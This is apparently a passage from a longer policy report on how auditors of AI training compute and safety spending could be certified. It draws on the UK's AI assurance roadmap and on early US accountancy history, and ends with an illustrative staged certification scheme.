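Much of a compute auditor's work is the same under any counting rule. Whether or not the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, an auditor has to match the invoices to the scheduler log, read the chips' counters and find out who could have edited the records. An exam could test these skills today. The people who passed it would then learn which parts of a rule cause trouble in practice, and could help rewrite them.

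The UK government has chosen roughly this order. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI audits and related services.

| Option | What it would show | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person has the right skills | Depends on good training and qualifications, and the profession's scope is hard to define |
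| Certify processes | A method, such as a bias audit, meets a standard | Slow, costly and hard to update, and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist |
| Accredit firms | An organisation is competent, impartial and consistent | Few standards exist to assess firms against |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) preferred to certify people first, and suggested starting with auditing as a specialism. Its worry about false consensus applies strongly to compute, because a quality mark for one way of calculating a total would imply that everyone had agreed on what the total includes.

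But DSIT thought that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might be premature, and asked for groundwork first. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, had launched by June 2026. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each role needs, and list the information auditors need from clients. A certificate would come later. Meanwhile UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems. None of this work appears to address training compute or safety spending in particular.

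Certifying auditors before the definitions are settled may lead readers to assume that the auditors' figures rest on agreed definitions. If a certified auditor signs off on a safety share of 12%, the figure will look official even if the auditor's exam never covered how to classify safety work. Practitioners who help write the rules may also prefer ones that suit their clients or limit their own liability.

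### Auditing a developer's own rule

A developer could instead publish its own counting rule, and the auditor would report only on whether the figure follows it. In 1932, a committee of the American Institute of Accountants proposed something similar for company accounts in letters to the New York Stock Exchange, later published as *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934). The committee said the case against imposing one detailed set of rules on all industrial companies was overwhelming, and it recommended a few broad principles. Within those principles, each company would choose its methods, disclose them and use them every year. The auditor would report whether the accounts followed those methods.

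The committee thought investors could cope with any reasonable method if they knew which one a company used and could trust the company not to change it without telling them. Its example was depreciation, which spreads the cost of a machine over its useful life. The charge for a single year could differ by 100% or more between acceptable methods, but an investor could still follow one company's progress if its method stayed the same. The second invented developer's possible totals differ by about as much, from 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training alone to 16.5 × 10^25 with every disputed item included.

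This would suit safety spending fairly well, because a reader could see whether a developer's share was rising or falling under its own definition. It would work less well for a legal threshold, because California has to compare every developer with the same 10^26 operations, and a developer could stay below that every year by consistently leaving out synthetic data. The committee acknowledged that regulators had already imposed detailed accounting rules on railroads and utilities, and compute thresholds are closer to those cases.

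Developers might also write rules that make them look good. Under the IAASB's standard, criteria that a company designs for itself are unsuitable if the result would mislead the intended users. It is also desirable for those users, or whoever hires the auditor, to confirm that the criteria meet the users' needs. A regulator could therefore approve the developer's note before the audit begins, though it would then be close to writing the common rule itself.

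### Government inspectors and direct measurement

Government inspectors could demand records by law and wouldn't depend on developers for their fees. Their agency could also resolve an unclear point by issuing a ruling, which a private auditor can't do. Chips with tamper-proof counters would further reduce the need to trust the developer's records or the auditor's judgement.

In the 1930s, the US Congress rejected both a corps of federal auditors and federal licensing, at the urging of independent auditors who testified (AICPA, 1978). *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) reports that leading auditors claimed they already had the necessary expertise and said a federal auditor would be costly and inefficient. The auditors had an obvious interest in saying so, but a shortage of expertise could be a real obstacle to government audits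 of AI, because a government would have to compete with developers' salaries for the few people who have trained very large models.

Even a perfect counter wouldn't remove the need for a definition. It could show how many operations a chip performed during a job, but not whether the job was a failed experiment or produced training data, and it would reveal even less about whether the job was safety work. Government inspectors would also need a definition, although government inspection would solve the problem of who pays the auditor and might speed up the rule-making.

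### What certified accountants signed before there were rules

New York set up the first exam for certified public accountants in 1896, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2026). The law took effect on 17 April, and the Banking Law Journal's *Certified public accountants. (C.P.A.)* (1896) reproduces it. Candidates had to be over 21, have a good character and pass the exam, though the state could waive the exam for established practitioners. The state could also revoke a certificate after a hearing. The certificate was not a licence to practise, since accountants without one could keep working as long as they didn't use the title.

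Previts reports that the exam covered accounting theory, commercial law, auditing and practical problems, and that the states had issued more than 5,000 certificates by 1920. The country still had no authoritative accounting principles. In October 1933, more than 37 years after New York's law, a stock exchange committee reported that the accountants' broad principles were generally accepted. Those principles left the detailed methods to each company.

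Demand for audits grew anyway. Bourveau and colleagues examined the annual reports of 1,528 US public companies and found that fewer than 30% had an auditor in 1900. By 1933, the year before federal law led to compulsory audits for listed companies, about 80% did. In this period, auditors generally vouched for a company's financial position instead of judging whether its accounts followed accepted principles.

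Their certificates gave readers less protection than the title suggested. The accountants' committee admitted in 1932 that the exact way a company applied the usual rule for valuing unsold goods often determined whether it showed a profit or a loss. Certified auditors could therefore have approved a profit at one company and a loss at another with much the same business. Investors also had little recourse. In 1919, a court held that an audit firm owed no duty to an investor who said he had lost money by relying on accounts it had certified.

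It is hard to tell how much the audits helped. Bourveau and colleagues found that shares in companies that chose to be audited were easier to trade than shares in companies that didn't. But when the new rules required other companies to be audited, their shares did not become significantly easier to trade relative to those of companies already audited. The earlier difference may have been due to the kind of company that chose an audit.

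Accountants helped to write the rules. The 1917 plan failed, but it still produced guidance on preparing balance sheets, written with the cooperation of the accountants' institute. The Federal Reserve (1929) says the guidance was meant to standardise the statements that companies gave banks when seeking credit. About 65,000 copies went out before it was revised in 1929.

The profession also narrowed what its members promised. According to a 1937 speech from the SEC, an early federal rule had accountants certify that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true and omitted nothing important. After the institute suggested its own form of report, regulators replaced this rule with one requiring accountants to describe the audit and give a clear opinion. Bourveau and colleagues link the wider move towards opinions on compliance to a court case that exposed auditors to claims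 from outsiders for gross negligence. The new wording protected auditors but was also more honest, because company accounts depend on many judgements that nobody can prove true.

This history favours certifying auditors early over waiting for complete definitions, since accountants found useful work and contributed to the rules. It also shows that accountants can be certified for decades without the figures they certify becoming comparable. A 37-year gap would do more damage with AI compute, because a regulator applying a compute threshold has to rely on somebody's figure, whereas an investor who distrusted a company's accounts could refuse to buy its shares.

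### What a certificate could claim at each stage

A certifying body could start by making a modest claim about auditors and expand it as the rules improve. The scheme below is an illustration, not a proposal from any regulator or professional body.

| State of the rule | Certificate in training compute | Certificate in safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| No common rule | The holder can calculate a total both ways, trace chip-hours to outside records and explain what a total includes | The holder can trace listed costs and GPU-hours to payroll, invoices and jobs |
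| Published rule | The holder can apply a named version of the rule | The holder has learnt a named classification rule, though others may apply it differently |
| Tested rule | The holder's totals for a set of test records were within a stated margin of the agreed answers | The holder's classifications agreed with an expert panel's at a stated rate |

Without a common rule, auditors would report only whether a total follows the developer's own note. They could say whether a developer has crossed a threshold only when every reasonable rule gives the same answer. The second invented developer's totals are all above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so an auditor could say that. The same totals fall on both sides of California's threshold of 10^26, so the auditor would have to report that the result depends on the rule.

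Once a regulator publishes a rule, the certificate should state which version it covers and lapse when the rule changes. A short test on the changes would be enough to renew it. The EU has roughly reached this stage for compute through the Commission's guidelines, but California's brief definition still leaves too much unspecified.

To test a rule, a regulator could give the same anonymised records to six teams working separately. Suppose five teams report between 9.5 and 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the sixth reports 10.5 × 10^25. The regulator would find out which words the sixth team had read differently, rewrite them and repeat the test with new records. The rule would pass when differences in interpretation no longer changed the totals by more than a margin announced in advance. Nobody appears to have run such a test on the Commission's guidelines.

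Safety spending is still at the first stage. An issuer could teach either Dean and Larsen's rule or Anthropic's, since both are public, but a certificate would be of little use until regulators, investors or other readers agreed to rely on that rule. The issuer would also need evidence that trained people classify projects consistently under the rule. Without that evidence, the certificate should cover only the tracing of costs.
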